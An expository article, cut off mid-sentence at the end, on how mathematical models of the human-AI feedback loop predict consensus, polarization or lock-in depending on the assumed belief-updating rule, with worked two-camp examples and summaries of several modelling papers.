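# How predictions about human-AI co-evolution depend on the assumed rule for human belief updating

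## The feedback loop and the outcomes the models predict

In human-AI co-evolution, people and AI systems continuously influence each other. People learn from what an AI tells them, and developers train the next version of the AI on what those people go on to say and choose. Researchers build mathematical models of this process to predict whether a population ends up agreeing, stays divided, or settles on a belief that it can no longer correct. Every such model needs an updating rule, the formula by which a modelled person changes a belief after hearing from another person or from an AI. Researchers use several such rules, which lead to different outcomes.

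The modelling tradition is much older than the AI. From the 1950s to the 1970s, researchers such as Robert Abelson and Morris DeGroot drew on conformity experiments and assumed that when people interact, their opinions always move somewhat closer together. Flache, Mäs and colleagues (2017) explain in *Models of Social Influence* that under this assumption everybody ends up agreeing, unless the social network is split into unconnected parts. Abelson knew that real communities often stay divided, and wondered "what on earth one must assume" to get two camps out of such a model. Researchers have since devoted much of the literature to answering him, usually by proposing a new updating rule. Later models added online platforms. In *Social Learning under Platform Influence* (2022), for example, people respond both to their neighbours and to the content a platform shows them.

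*Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) proposes the mutual influence of people and AI as a new field of study between AI research and complexity science. Its main cases are recommender systems, which pick posts, products or driving routes for a user, but it also includes chatbots. One example is a simulation of predictive policing. Software sends officers to the districts with the most predicted crime, and the crimes they discover and report there feed the next prediction. More officers discover more crime, so the software keeps sending them back. This loop makes the simulated distribution of crime drift away from the historical one, even though nobody in the simulation reports anything false.

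### The loop, step by step

With beliefs in place of crime reports, the loop runs as follows:

1. People state what they believe, in posts, messages or conversations with an AI.
2. A developer trains an AI on those statements.
3. People consult the AI, and it answers.
4. Each person updates the belief in the light of the answer.
5. The developer retrains the AI on what people say now, and the process returns to step 3.

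Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, put this into three equations:

$$m(t)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,p_i(t)$$

$$a(t+1)=\rho\,a(t)+(1-\rho)\,m(t)$$

$$p_i(t+1)=(1-\beta_i)\sum_j T_{ij}\,p_j(t)+\beta_i\,a(t)$$

Here $p_i(t)$ is the belief of person $i$ in round $t$, and $m(t)$ is the average belief in the training data. The weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1 but need not be equal, since some groups write more online than others. The AI's answer is $a(t)$, and $\rho$ is the share of the old answer that is kept after a retraining. The last line is the updating rule, in which person $i$ combines people's beliefs, giving weight $T_{ij}$ to person $j$'s, and then mixes the result with the AI's answer. Person $i$'s reliance, $\beta_i$, is the weight between 0 and 1 that they give to the AI's answer in one round.

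This AI is a shared AI, which gives everyone the same answer. *Reaching a Consensus in Predictive Loops* (Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner, 2026) models a personal AI, which adapts its answer to each user. In each round, a platform predicts each person's opinion and shows them content that matches the prediction. People then talk among themselves for a number of steps, and the platform retrains on the opinions they express afterwards. The approach comes from performative prediction, the study of predictions that change what they predict. That field's notion of a resting point is useful for the whole subject. The loop reaches a resting point when retraining on the latest data gives back the AI already in use.

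Some models that look similar leave out step 5. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) models a social network in which an AI rewrites the posts that people send each other. People's opinions change, but the AI's way of rewriting stays fixed, and people have no way to change it. This kind of model can show how a constant bias affects a population.

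We only partly know how well step 5 matches practice. Banihashem, Collina and colleagues, in *Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics*, observe that developers increasingly retrain AI systems on data from interaction with users, typically without deliberately exploring alternatives. Pedreschi and colleagues point out that the available data usually record what users chose but not the recommendations they had seen beforehand, and that outsiders do not know how often platforms retrain. The timing of the loop is therefore mostly an assumption as well.

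### Turning a belief into a number

Most of these models represent a belief as a single number between 0 and 1. On a contested question, the number is a position from 0 ("against") to 1 ("in favour"). On a question of fact, it can be the probability a person assigns to a statement being true.

Surveys provide such numbers directly. The European Social Survey asks people to place themselves between 0 ("unification already gone too far") and 10 ("unification go further"), and dividing the answer by ten puts it between 0 and 1. Text has to be scored first. Tsirtsis and colleagues scored social media posts with five classifiers per topic. Each classifier measured whether a post was closer to the typical text in favour or the typical text against, and the post's score was their average, weighted towards the more accurate classifiers. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) had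 one language model find the two most extreme stances in a set of belief statements and another place each statement between them. Neither text method quite measures how strongly somebody holds a view. With the classifiers, for example, a post can score 0.9 because its wording is typical of one side.

A single number leaves out much of what a person thinks about a topic. A person at 0.5 may be undecided or may hold a firm middle view. The number also can't show that opinions on one topic often go together with opinions on others. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, notes that people also keep some opinions to themselves, and that what they say in public can be milder or more extreme than their private view. This difference between public and private opinion matters more here than in older models, because the AI trains only on what people say.

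Predictions can also depend on how the opinion scale is spaced. A survey scale puts opinions in order, and any relabelling that keeps the order is equally valid. Carpentras, Dinkelberg and Quayle (2020), in *A new degree of freedom for opinion dynamics models*, give the example of two people, one for Donald Trump and one against, who talk until both hold the average of their opinions. If the scale puts them at 0.3 and 0.9, they end at 0.6, both in favour. If it puts them at 0.4 and 0.6, they end up neutral, and if it puts them at 0.2 and 0.6, both end up against him. There is some evidence that survey answers are unevenly spaced. When the polling firm YouGov asked people to rate common survey answers from 0 to 10, "good" scored 6.92 and "bad" 2.60, so "bad" lies further from the midpoint than "good". Carpentras and colleagues also found in simulations that changing the scale can alter the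 number of final opinion clusters. A prediction about which side wins is therefore less reliable than it looks unless it holds on more than one reasonable scale.

### The two-camp example

A very small population is enough to compare the rules. Half the people are at 0.2 and half at 0.8, with a gap of 0.6 between the camps. Everyone is 0.3 away from the mean of 0.5, so the variance is 0.3² = 0.09. A shared AI reports the mean of what people say, initially 0.5, a view that nobody holds. Reliance is 0.2 for everyone. People do not talk to each other or receive outside news, and the developer retrains the AI after every round.

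This example is roughly the model of Acemoglu and colleagues with equal training weights, immediate retraining ($\rho=0$) and people who listen only to themselves and the AI. Their theorems require some delay in retraining and a network that links everyone, so they may not hold here. The example is too simple to forecast anything, but a reader can work out each round by hand and change one assumption at a time.

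When an AI answers with the mean opinion, its answer depends on the scale used to measure opinions. If two equal camps hold opinions of 0.2 and 0.8, the mean is 0.5. Squaring keeps the order of the opinions but moves the camps to 0.04 and 0.64. Their mean is then 0.34, which corresponds to about 0.58 on the original scale. The change of scale has made the AI's neutral answer mildly favourable without anyone changing their mind.

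### Five outcomes and how to measure them

Five main terms describe where a population ends up in the models. The table gives one measure for each term and its value in the two-camp example before anyone consults the AI.

| Outcome | Meaning | Measure | Two-camp example at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Everyone holds the same opinion, or nearly | Standard deviation, which is 0 in full consensus | 0.3 |
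| Fragmentation | Several stable opinion clusters | Effective number of opinions | 2 |
| Polarization | Camps move further apart | Rise in the average distance between two random people, doubled so that the maximum is 1 | Starts from 0.6 |
| Diversity loss | The spread of beliefs falls | Drop in variance | Starts from 0.09 |
| Lock-in | A belief or value becomes dominant and stays so even against new evidence | How far the average moves after contrary evidence arrives | No value until evidence arrives |

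The effective number of opinions comes from political science, where researchers use it to count parties. If $p_k$ is the share of people in cluster $k$, it equals $1/\sum_k p_k^2$. Two equal clusters give 2, while a 90 to 10 split gives about 1.2 because most people share one opinion. Entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, also measures how varied opinions are, but it is more sensitive to small groups.

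These measures can give conflicting results for the same population. If the two camps move to 0.49 and 0.51, the effective number of opinions is still 2, but the variance falls from 0.09 to 0.0001. Someone who counts clusters would report no loss of diversity, while someone who uses variance would report an almost complete loss.

Polarization is worse in this respect. Starnini and colleagues suggest a population spread evenly over the scale as a sensible dividing line between consensus and polarization. On the doubled average distance, the two-camp example scores 0.6 and an even spread scores 0.667, so the two camps count as less polarized than an even spread. On the doubled standard deviation, the two camps still score 0.6 but an even spread scores only 0.577, so the two camps count as more polarized. Starnini and colleagues doubt that any one measure will win general acceptance. For a model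 of the loop, it is safer to ask whether a score rises or falls over time. Two camps that stay at 0.2 and 0.8 are fragmented but not polarizing, because their score does not change.

### Three things called lock-in

Lock-in is the outcome that worries people most, and the word covers at least three different events: opinions become identical, the average opinion stops moving, or a false belief is held with certainty. A model may produce any one of these without the others.

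Losing diversity of belief is not always bad. Acemoglu and colleagues model a population in which everyone ends up with the same belief, with or without the AI. They measure the learning gap, which is the distance between that shared belief and the average of everything people privately knew at the start. If the gap is zero, the population has pooled its information perfectly, and the loss of diversity is a result of learning.

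Wu and colleagues prove that in networks where everyone has the same number of contacts and is equally open to influence, the final average opinion equals the original average, however much people rely on the platform. The variance of opinions, however, falls as reliance rises. Anyone who tracked only the average in that model would see no change, even as people's opinions moved closer to it.

A model can show false certainty only if it includes a true value and some measure of how sure people are, and many models lack these. Qiu and colleagues include both, with people who estimate an unknown quantity and hold a probability distribution over it. In their Bayesian model, enough mutual trust between people and AI makes convergence on a false value inevitable. Their paper also uses "lock-in" more loosely, for a set of ideas that has become dominant and persistent, and treats diversity loss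 as its observable sign. Diversity loss is a reasonable warning sign, but it cannot by itself distinguish a population that has locked in an error from one that has learned something. The two-camp example as it stands has no true value, so it can show beliefs losing their spread or their average staying still, but not false certainty.

### Changing a parameter and changing the rule

A modeller who wants to know how far to trust one of these outcomes can vary two kinds of thing. A parameter is a number inside a rule, such as reliance. Changing the rule means changing what a person's response depends on. These are the main candidates:

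- Averaging rule (the DeGroot model): the new belief is a weighted average of one's own belief and those heard.
- Anchored averaging (the Friedkin-Johnsen model): people average, but with a permanent pull towards their own original opinion.
- Naive Bayesian: people update by Bayes' theorem, the formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, but with a wrong model of the AI as a source.
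- Informed Bayesian: people use the same theorem and allow for how the AI's answers arise.
- Bounded confidence: people move only towards opinions closer to their own than a fixed distance, the confidence bound.
- Repulsive influence: people move away from opinions that are too distant or that come from a disliked group.
- Identity-protective updating: people weight evidence by whether it fits the views of their group.

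Changing a parameter can change the kind of outcome even when the updating rule stays the same. In *Social Learning under Platform Influence*, a weak platform combined with many connections between people who start out with different opinions makes consensus likely, while a strong platform makes lasting disagreement and high polarization likely. Wu and colleagues find the opposite effect for a parameter that sounds similar, with people coming closer to consensus the more they rely on their platform. The two models differ in more than one assumption, so the reversal has no single obvious cause, but it shows that "platform influence" does not always move opinions in the same direction.

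Changing the rule tends to matter more than changing a parameter value, because a new rule can produce outcomes that no parameter value could produce under the old one. Flache and colleagues sort the classical models by which outcomes their rules allow. If connected people always draw closer, opinions on a continuous scale end in consensus. If only similar people influence each other, separate clusters can survive, but no opinion leaves the initial range. Camps can move beyond that range only if the rule includes repulsion. *Polarization on Social Media* traces the conflicting predictions about online communities to different assumptions about how a person reacts to an opposing view.

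The two kinds of change can overlap. Anchored averaging with the anchor set to zero is plain averaging. Similarly, a confidence bound of 1 excludes nobody on a scale from 0 to 1, so a modeller who varies the bound from 0.1 to 1 changes the rule by adjusting a single number. Repulsion requires a different rule, because averaging with non-negative weights never pushes a person away from what they hear.

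In the two-camp example, raising reliance from 0.2 to 0.4 changes a parameter, while letting people ignore any answer more than 0.25 away from their own view changes the rule. This rule change matters from the first round because the AI's first answer is 0.3 away from everyone's view. Whichever rule a modeller picks, the question is whether the gap of 0.6 between the camps closes, settles at a smaller value, stays the same or grows.

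## Averaging rules, with and without an anchor

Averaging is the oldest updating rule, and many models of the human-AI loop start from it. Plain averaging gives a person's original opinion no special weight once they have moved away from it, whereas anchored averaging includes that opinion in every later update. This difference determines whether the two camps merge or stay apart.

### The two formulas

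Written as a formula, the DeGroot model is:

$$p_i(t+1)=\sum_j T_{ij}\,p_j(t)$$

The weights $T_{ij}$ are never negative and add up to 1 for each person, including the weight that person gives to their own current belief. A weighted average always lies within the range of its inputs, so the highest opinion in the population can't rise and the lowest can't fall. If everyone can influence everyone else, directly or through intermediaries, opinions normally converge to a single value. They can instead cycle forever, as when two people each fully adopt the other's view at every step. This can't happen in a connected population if at least one person gives some weight to their own view.

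The Friedkin-Johnsen model, from 1990, adds an anchor:

$$p_i(t+1)=(1-s_i)\,p_i(0)+s_i\sum_j T_{ij}\,p_j(t)$$

Here $s_i$ is the person's susceptibility, the share of the new opinion that is open to influence, and $1-s_i$ is their stubbornness. If everyone's susceptibility is 1, the rule is the DeGroot model. If everyone's is below 1, opinions still settle, but usually at different values for different people.

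Plain averaging suits factual questions on which people hold different pieces of information and have no reason to prefer their own first guess. Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, point to one behavioural justification for it, which is that people who can't recall everything they have heard may treat their contacts' current beliefs as a summary. Models that use the rule are also easy to solve, which probably explains much of its popularity.

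Anchored averaging suits values and political opinions, because whatever produced the original opinion, such as upbringing or material interests, is often still there after the conversation. Tsirtsis and colleagues chose it to balance realism and tractability, and note that researchers have tested it in experiments with people and on real-world data. A modeller who uses it should be able to say what the anchor stands for, because a model cannot explain why real populations disagree if the anchor was added only because they do.

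### The two camps, round by round

Under plain averaging, people in the two-camp example give weight 0.8 to their current opinion and 0.2 to the AI's answer of 0.5. After one round the camps are at 0.26 and 0.74, so the gap has fallen from 0.6 to 0.48. The mean is still 0.5, so the retrained AI gives the same answer. Every round multiplies the gap by 0.8. After ten rounds it is 0.064, and it approaches zero in the long run.

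With an anchor, the weight of 0.8 goes to the original opinion instead of the current one. The first round gives the same result as it does without an anchor, because the original and current opinions are still the same. In the second round, however, the lower camp's opinion is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5, which is 0.26 again. The gap stays at 0.48 permanently.

An anchor can also move. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models personal AI assistants that keep a running estimate of their users' values. Each assistant draws its user back towards this estimate, which lags behind the user's current values. In the full model, people also learn from a changing environment, and the main danger is that the assistant holds them to values that no longer fit the environment.

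In a simplified version of the two-camp example, each person moves 20% of the way towards the population's mean and 20% of the way towards their own assistant's estimate in each round, while the estimate moves 10% of the way towards the user's current opinion. The gap between the camps shrinks much more slowly than under plain averaging, but it still shrinks to zero because the assistant's estimate, which acts as the anchor, keeps moving towards the user's opinion.

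| Gap between the camps | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.064 | 0 |
| Moving anchor | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Fixed anchor | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

All three rules give the same gap after one round, so an experiment in which people consult an AI only once cannot show which long-run prediction to believe, however precisely it measures reliance.

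The size of the remaining gap also depends on the strength of the fixed anchor. If people give weight 0.05 to their original opinion and apply plain averaging with the remaining 0.95, the gap settles at 0.125. With an anchor of 0.1, it settles at about 0.21. Any fixed anchor prevents complete consensus, but a weak one leaves a population that most observers would describe as nearly in agreement, so the size of the gap is more informative than whether it is exactly zero.

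### A platform that predicts each user's opinion

So far everyone has received the same answer. Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner (2026), in *Opinion Dynamics in Learning Systems*, analyse the predictive platform described earlier, which is a personal AI. Each round has three steps:

1. In the platform step, each person starts from a mixture of their innate opinion and the platform's prediction $f_i$, namely $(1-\beta_i)\,p_i(0)+\beta_i f_i$. As before, $\beta_i$ is reliance.
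2. In the peer step, people talk to their contacts and update by anchored averaging. Their anchor is the mixture from the platform step.
3. The platform retrains. In the main version of the model, its next prediction for each person is exactly the opinion that the person now expresses.

Assuming perfect prediction separates the effect of the feedback from the effect of the platform's mistakes. The choice of anchor in the peer step matters because the anchor contains the platform's latest prediction, which contains the results of the previous round's conversations. Opinions that have already moved closer together therefore become part of the next starting point.

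When everyone has the same reliance $\beta$, the resting point is

$$p^{*}=(1-\beta)(I-\beta\Psi)^{-1}\Psi\,p(0)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\Psi$ is the matrix that converts the opinions at the start of a peer step into those at its end. Expanding the inverse makes the formula easier to read:

$$p^{*}=(1-\beta)\left(\Psi+\beta\Psi^2+\beta^2\Psi^3+\dots\right)p(0)$$

Each further power of $\Psi$ applies one more peer step to the innate opinions, so the resting point is a weighted average of what people would think after one peer step, after two, and so on. The average number of steps is $1/(1-\beta)$, which is 2 when reliance is 0.5 and 10 when it is 0.9.

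Two people with innate opinions of 0.2 and 0.8 are enough to show the effect. Each listens only to the other, with a susceptibility of 0.5. If they talk until their opinions settle, the gap between them shrinks to a third of its starting size. Without the platform, it therefore falls from 0.6 to 0.2. With a reliance of 0.5, each round's starting gap is half the innate gap plus half the gap $d$ left by the last round, so the resting point solves $d=(0.3+0.5d)/3$, which gives $d=0.12$. At a reliance of 0.9 the gap is about 0.029, and at 0.99 it is 0.003.

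Wu and colleagues prove that this pattern extends to larger networks. As reliance approaches 1 for everyone, opinions approach consensus on any connected network where each person is partly, but not completely, open to their peers. Without the platform, anchored averaging would leave these people in disagreement. The disagreement shrinks because innate opinions enter each round with weight $1-\beta$, which approaches zero. The theorem is a result about feedback, but its limiting case describes people who have almost lost the anchor of their original views and behave much like a population that uses plain averaging.

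The peer step is also essential, because if people ignore each other, a platform that predicts everyone perfectly only repeats their own opinions to them, and nobody's opinion changes. In the two-camp example, giving each person such a personal AI would leave the gap at 0.6, with or without an anchor. Replacing a shared AI with a personal one can therefore matter as much as changing the updating rule.

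Real platforms do not observe everyone, and this creates another route to agreement. If a platform has no data on some users and predicts that they hold the average opinion of the users it does observe, it works like a shared AI for the unobserved group. A user who never listens to their contacts will still pick up the opinions of strangers through the platform. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *How predictions drive consensus* (2026) gives a shopping example in which one person views five products and buys a laptop, and a stranger who views the same five products the next day probably gets a recommendation for that laptop.

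Wu and colleagues tested whether the results hold on a less tidy network by simulating a connected group of 2,163 users of the social network Pokec. They scored what users had written in their profiles about smoking and treated the scores as innate opinions. They ran 30 retraining rounds with four types of platform: perfect prediction, the mean opinion, linear regression and a small neural network. The platform received the opinions of 80% of the users and predicted the rest. The variance of opinions fell towards zero with all four types.

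The network and starting opinions in this simulation are real, but the updating rule and its parameters are assumptions. Reliance averaged about 0.9 and susceptibility to peers about 0.1. The theory already predicts near-consensus when reliance is this heavy, and the simulation can't show whether people rely on platforms that much. With the neural network as predictor, though, opinions sometimes failed to settle, and Wu and colleagues leave the stability of that case to future work.

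### What people agree on, and how fast the AI retrains

In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, whose three equations appear in the previous section, people average beliefs without an anchor. They are therefore certain to agree, and the important outcome is the size of the learning gap. Each person starts with one noisy observation of an unknown quantity. All observations are equally reliable, so the best possible consensus is their simple average.

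The consensus is a weighted average of the starting beliefs, and the weights can be unequal even without an AI. Acemoglu and colleagues divide the population into a majority and a minority whose members mostly talk within their own group. Suppose the majority is twice as large as the minority and two people are five times as likely to be in contact if they belong to the same group. The model's formulas then give the majority about 76% of the influence on the consensus, although it made only 67% of the observations. An AI trained on current beliefs learns this skew and passes it back to the population.

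A developer might try to correct this by changing how much each group's text counts in training, but the developer doesn't know exactly how segregated the population is or how much each group relies on the AI. Acemoglu and colleagues find that whether any range of training weights would reduce the learning gap in all the cases under consideration depends on $\rho$, the share of its old answer that the AI keeps when it retrains. Such a range exists when $\rho$ is above a threshold, but not below it. A higher $\rho$ helps because the AI replaces its answers more slowly, so it draws on a longer history of beliefs and follows the current skew less closely.

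The proof requires a wide range of segregation levels. If the majority is twice the size of the minority, the range has to include populations in which contact within a group is more than 40 times as likely as contact between groups. Acemoglu and colleagues say that this condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the threshold may also exist in milder cases, though the theorem does not establish this.

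Simple corrections to the training weights can also go wrong. For the same group sizes, putting more than 80% of the weight on the majority always makes learning worse than it would be without an AI, and the harm grows as segregation rises. If reliance is fairly low, favouring the minority helps only at intermediate levels of segregation. The extra weight overcorrects when the groups mix freely, and the feedback amplifies the minority's view too much when they hardly mix.

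Acemoglu and colleagues also compare one global AI with local ones in a setting with two topics, where each group has first-hand information about one of them. A local AI trains only on the group that knows its topic, and that group relies on it more than the other group does. Local AIs improve learning on both topics compared with having no AI. Replacing them with a global AI that uses the same training weights for both topics makes learning worse on at least one. This conclusion depends on somebody knowing which group is well informed about which topic, because a developer could not build the local AIs otherwise.

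The paper describes improvements as "robust" if they hold across all these networks and patterns of AI use. In every case, people update by plain averaging, so the results do not show what would happen under another updating rule. With permanent anchors, people would usually not end up with a single shared belief, and the learning gap would need a new definition.

The two-camp example gives some idea of what an anchor would change. Suppose the camp at 0.8 writes three quarters of the training text, so that the AI answers 0.65. Under plain averaging, everyone ends up at 0.65. With anchors, the camps settle at 0.29 and 0.77, and the average opinion is 0.53. The unequal training data raise the average under both rules, but only a fifth as much with anchors.

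### Silent users

Unequal training data are likely because most people on social media read much more than they write. Theologis, Gionis and colleagues (2026), in *Not Everyone Has a Voice, or an Ear, on Social Media*, cite a rule of thumb that 90% of users only observe, 9% contribute occasionally and 1% produce most of the content. In their Poster-Observer model, which doesn't include AI, people update by anchored averaging, but each person posts and reads only with some probability in each round. When a contact doesn't post, the reader shifts that contact's weight to their own most recent opinion.

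With random posting, opinions keep fluctuating instead of reaching a fixed point, although the long-run distribution of the fluctuations is stable. Expected opinions still follow a Friedkin-Johnsen model, with weights that reflect how often people post and read.

Theologis and colleagues simulated two communities of 50 people with innate opinions of 0 and 1. When everybody posted and read in every round, the average opinion was 0.516 and the variance 0.161. They then had the community at 0 post and read half the time, and varied how often the other community did each. If the community at 1 read a lot but rarely posted, the average fell to about 0.48. If it posted a lot but rarely read, the average rose to about 0.53. The variance rose to between about 0.20 and 0.25 because people who miss each other's posts influence each other less.

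The fluctuation depends on the anchors. Under plain averaging, random posting would still lead a connected population to consensus, and chance would affect only which opinion it settled on. Once everyone agreed, no post could change anyone's opinion.

Something similar happens when a shared AI trains on whoever happened to post. In the two-camp example, its answer would vary from round to round, but it would move both camps by the same amount. The gap would still shrink by a factor of 0.8 under plain averaging and stay at 0.48 with anchors, while the anchored camps moved up and down together. A measurement from a single round could show a shift in opinion that the next round reverses.

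### Messages that an AI rewrites

An AI can also influence people by editing what they say to each other. Tsirtsis and colleagues asked nine language models to draft and improve posts on contested topics, with instructions to preserve their meaning. All nine shifted the opinions expressed in particular directions. When improving existing posts, for instance, gemma-3-12b-it made them more favourable on every topic tested except atheism.

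Their mathematical model uses anchored averaging, with people seeing AI-edited versions of each other's opinions. In the simplest case, the AI turns an opinion $x$ into $mx+(1-m)\nu$, where $\nu$ is the AI's neutral point, the one opinion it leaves unchanged, and $m$ is the share of the original opinion it keeps. This has the same effect as giving everyone an extra, invisible contact who always holds the opinion $\nu$, much like a committed agent.

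Because people repeat and re-edit opinions that the AI has already shifted, the bias can accumulate. If everyone has the same susceptibility $s$ and the same total influence on others, the final shift in the average opinion equals the bias of a single edit multiplied by

$$\frac{s}{1-sm}$$

If the average opinion is 0.5, the neutral point is 0.8 and the AI keeps 90% of each opinion, one round of editing moves the average by 0.03. With a susceptibility of 0.5, the multiplier is about 0.9 and the final shift is about 0.027. With a susceptibility of 0.7, the shift is about 0.057. Under plain averaging, where susceptibility is 1, the multiplier is 10 and the whole population ends up at 0.8. Without an anchor, any constant bias eventually moves everyone to the neutral point, though a weaker bias takes longer.

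Tsirtsis and colleagues simulated a Twitter network of about 80,000 users, with editing biases estimated from gemma-3-12b-it, and found shifts of up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. Amplification was strongest among users with low stubbornness, as the formula suggests. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar contrast in simulated populations of language models. Agents without anchors turned small distortions in their messages into a confidently wrong consensus, while anchored agents largely absorbed them.

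### Errors that grow without limit

Bos and Bosi make a more alarming prediction, in which errors can spread through society and the AI's training data and keep growing. They track the average error in society, $e$, and the error in the AI's output, $q$:

$$e(t+1)=c\,e(t)+b\,q(t)$$

$$q(t+1)=\gamma\,q(t)+(1-\gamma)\,e(t)$$

The coefficient $c$ measures how much of society's error people pass on, and $b$ how much error enters from the AI. Errors die out if $c+b$ is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. The retraining parameter $\gamma$ does not appear in this condition, so in this model faster retraining can't by itself turn a stable system into an unstable one.

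Suppose people get 30% of their information from AI and correct 10% of errors in each round, and nobody filters the AI's output. If people only average what they hear, $c$ is 0.63 and $b$ is 0.27. The sum is 0.9, so errors die out. Errors grow only if the model also assumes amplification, which Bos and Bosi represent with a factor for effects such as resharing and ranking algorithms. If errors grow by 20% whenever people pass them on, $c$ rises to about 0.76 and the sum to about 1.03. Filtering out half of the AI's errors would lower the sum to about 0.89.

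With ordinary averaging weights, the sum stays below 1 as long as people correct any errors at all. The runaway growth therefore comes from the amplification factor, and evidence for the retraining loop alone would not support predicting it. The equations are also an approximation for beliefs close to the truth, so they are better suited to finding when errors start to grow than to predicting how large they would become.

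### Consensus that the rule builds in

Plain averaging on a connected network normally ends in consensus even without AI, so a modeller who uses it can't present consensus as a finding about AI. Acemoglu and colleagues instead compare where the consensus lies with and without the AI.

In the two-camp example, the camps merge because everyone is assumed to move a fixed share of the way towards the same source, again and again. Retraining contributes nothing, since a printed notice that always gave the answer 0.5 would have exactly the same effect if people kept giving it a weight of 0.2. The mistake is harder to spot here because the people never talk to each other. The camps stay at 0.2 and 0.8 without the AI and merge with it, so the AI seems to be responsible.

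A modeller can check for this by running the model without the AI, with an AI frozen at its first answer, and with an AI that retrains. Only the difference between the last two runs is an effect of the loop. Those two runs give the same result in the two-camp example. In the two-person version of the platform model at a reliance of 0.5, a frozen platform would keep predicting the innate opinions and leave the gap at 0.2, while retraining narrows it by 0.08, to 0.12.

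## Bayesian rules, with and without knowledge of the loop

Under a Bayesian rule, the weight a person gives the AI's answer depends on how certain they already are and how reliable they think the AI is, whereas averaging rules fix that weight. The modeller therefore has to specify what people believe about the source as well as about the topic. For example, a naive Bayesian may treat the AI as an independent source even though it has learned from the people it advises, while an informed one allows for this.

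### Updating with precisions

Many Bayesian models describe a belief by a bell curve with a best estimate and a variance. The inverse of the variance is the precision, which measures how certain the person is. When a person combines two independent pieces of information with estimates $m_1$ and $m_2$ and precisions $q_1$ and $q_2$, the precisions add up and the new estimate is

$$m=\frac{q_1m_1+q_2m_2}{q_1+q_2}$$

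Suppose someone has an estimate of 0.2 with a precision of 4, and an AI gives the answer 0.5, which they assign a precision of 1. Their new estimate is 0.26, with a precision of 5. Averaging with a reliance of 0.2 would also give 0.26. But the Bayesian is now more certain, so a second answer with a precision of 1 would get a weight of one sixth instead of one fifth.

Adding precisions is correct only if the two pieces of information are independent. If the AI's answer partly reflects what the person told it earlier, a person who adds the precisions counts the same evidence twice.

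### How double counting can lock in an error

Qiu and colleagues build their lock-in model on this mistake. In the model, people try to estimate an unknown quantity, and each makes a new, unbiased but noisy observation in every round. A person's private estimate is the average of their own observations. They combine it with the AI's latest answer to form an aggregate belief, which is the only belief available to the AI.

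A trust matrix records how much each party trusts every other party. Each entry is a factor by which one party multiplies the precision that another claims. A factor of 0 means ignoring the other party, and a factor of 1 means trusting them as much as oneself. In the human-AI version, the $N$ parties are one AI and $N-1$ users. The AI applies a factor of $\lambda_1$ to every user, every user applies a factor of $\lambda_2$ to the AI, and users do not talk to each other.

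The threshold follows from tracking precision alone. If one observation adds 1 to a person's precision and the AI collects no evidence of its own, then

$$q_{\text{user}}(t+1)=(t+1)+\lambda_2\,q_{\text{AI}}(t)$$

$$q_{\text{AI}}(t+1)=(N-1)\lambda_1\,q_{\text{user}}(t)$$

Putting the second equation into the first gives

$$q_{\text{user}}(t+2)=(t+2)+(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2\,q_{\text{user}}(t)$$

The term $t+2$ is the user's private evidence. The last term is the user's own earlier certainty, which the AI passes back in a form that looks like new information. If $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$ is above 1, that certainty comes back larger.

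With 100 users and both weights at 0.12, the product is 1.44. Counted precision then grows by a factor of 1.2 per round in the long run, while each user still makes only one observation per round. An observation made 50 rounds after another counts about 1/9,000 as much, so later evidence can barely correct early errors. With both weights at 0.05, the product is 0.25. Only a quarter of what goes in comes back through the AI, so private evidence keeps its influence and beliefs reach the truth, as they also do when the product is exactly 1. Qiu and colleagues extend the result to trust that differs between users and changes slowly over time. The condition is then that the sum of the users' individual products $\lambda_1\lambda_2$ stays above 1.

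The printed theorem wrongly states that the private estimate fails to reach the truth. A private estimate is an average of independent, unbiased observations, so it reaches the truth whatever the trust weights are. The proof is about the aggregate belief, and the result holds for that. The proof also overstates how fast the influence of later observations falls, but this does not affect the conclusion. Above the threshold, the earliest observations keep a fixed share of the final aggregate belief, so their errors never average out.

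However, "false" can mean only slightly wrong here. In the example with weights of 0.12, the final estimate is about as accurate as a simple average of the first 11 rounds of observations by all 100 users. Its typical error is roughly 3% of that of a single observation. Even with extreme trust, the population would pool 100 observations from the first round, which reduces the typical error to about 10% of that of a single observation. A large population in this model therefore ends up close to the truth but much too certain of its estimate. The estimate would be badly wrong only if there were very few observers, if everyone's observations shared a bias, or if the quantity changed after people had stopped responding to evidence. The last case best fits the usual meaning of lock-in, but the model assumes that the quantity is constant.

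*Naive Bayesian Learning in Social Networks* (2018) reports a similar pattern for people who learn from each other. Their consensus is right on average but keeps some random error. Giving more precise information to a central but poorly informed person can even make the consensus less accurate, because others already listen to that person too much. A shared AI is an extremely central source because all its users learn from it.

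### Changing one assumption at a time

In the lock-in model, the AI adds up its users' precisions, so its claimed certainty grows with the number of users. With 100 users and $\lambda_1=0.12$, it claims 12 times the precision of a typical user. Suppose it averages its users instead, giving each a weight of $1/(N-1)$. The product becomes

$$(N-1)\times\frac{1}{N-1}\times\lambda_2=\lambda_2$$

Lock-in now requires $\lambda_2$ to exceed 1, meaning users trust the AI more than themselves. The number of users no longer matters. The AI in Acemoglu and colleagues' model also averages, although people in that model have no precisions to inflate.

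It is unclear which version is more realistic. If 100 people have independent evidence, their average is 100 times as precise as one person's estimate, so an AI that expresses only their average certainty understates how precise its estimate is. But Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows, and that large populations therefore do not automatically cross the threshold. The prediction depends on how an AI's apparent certainty grows with the number of people it has learned from, which the retraining loop does not determine.

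Another change is to let each party leave out what it first heard from the other. Users tell the AI only about their own observations, and the AI's answer to a user leaves out whatever that user told it. Each user then hears about the private evidence of the other $N-2$ users:

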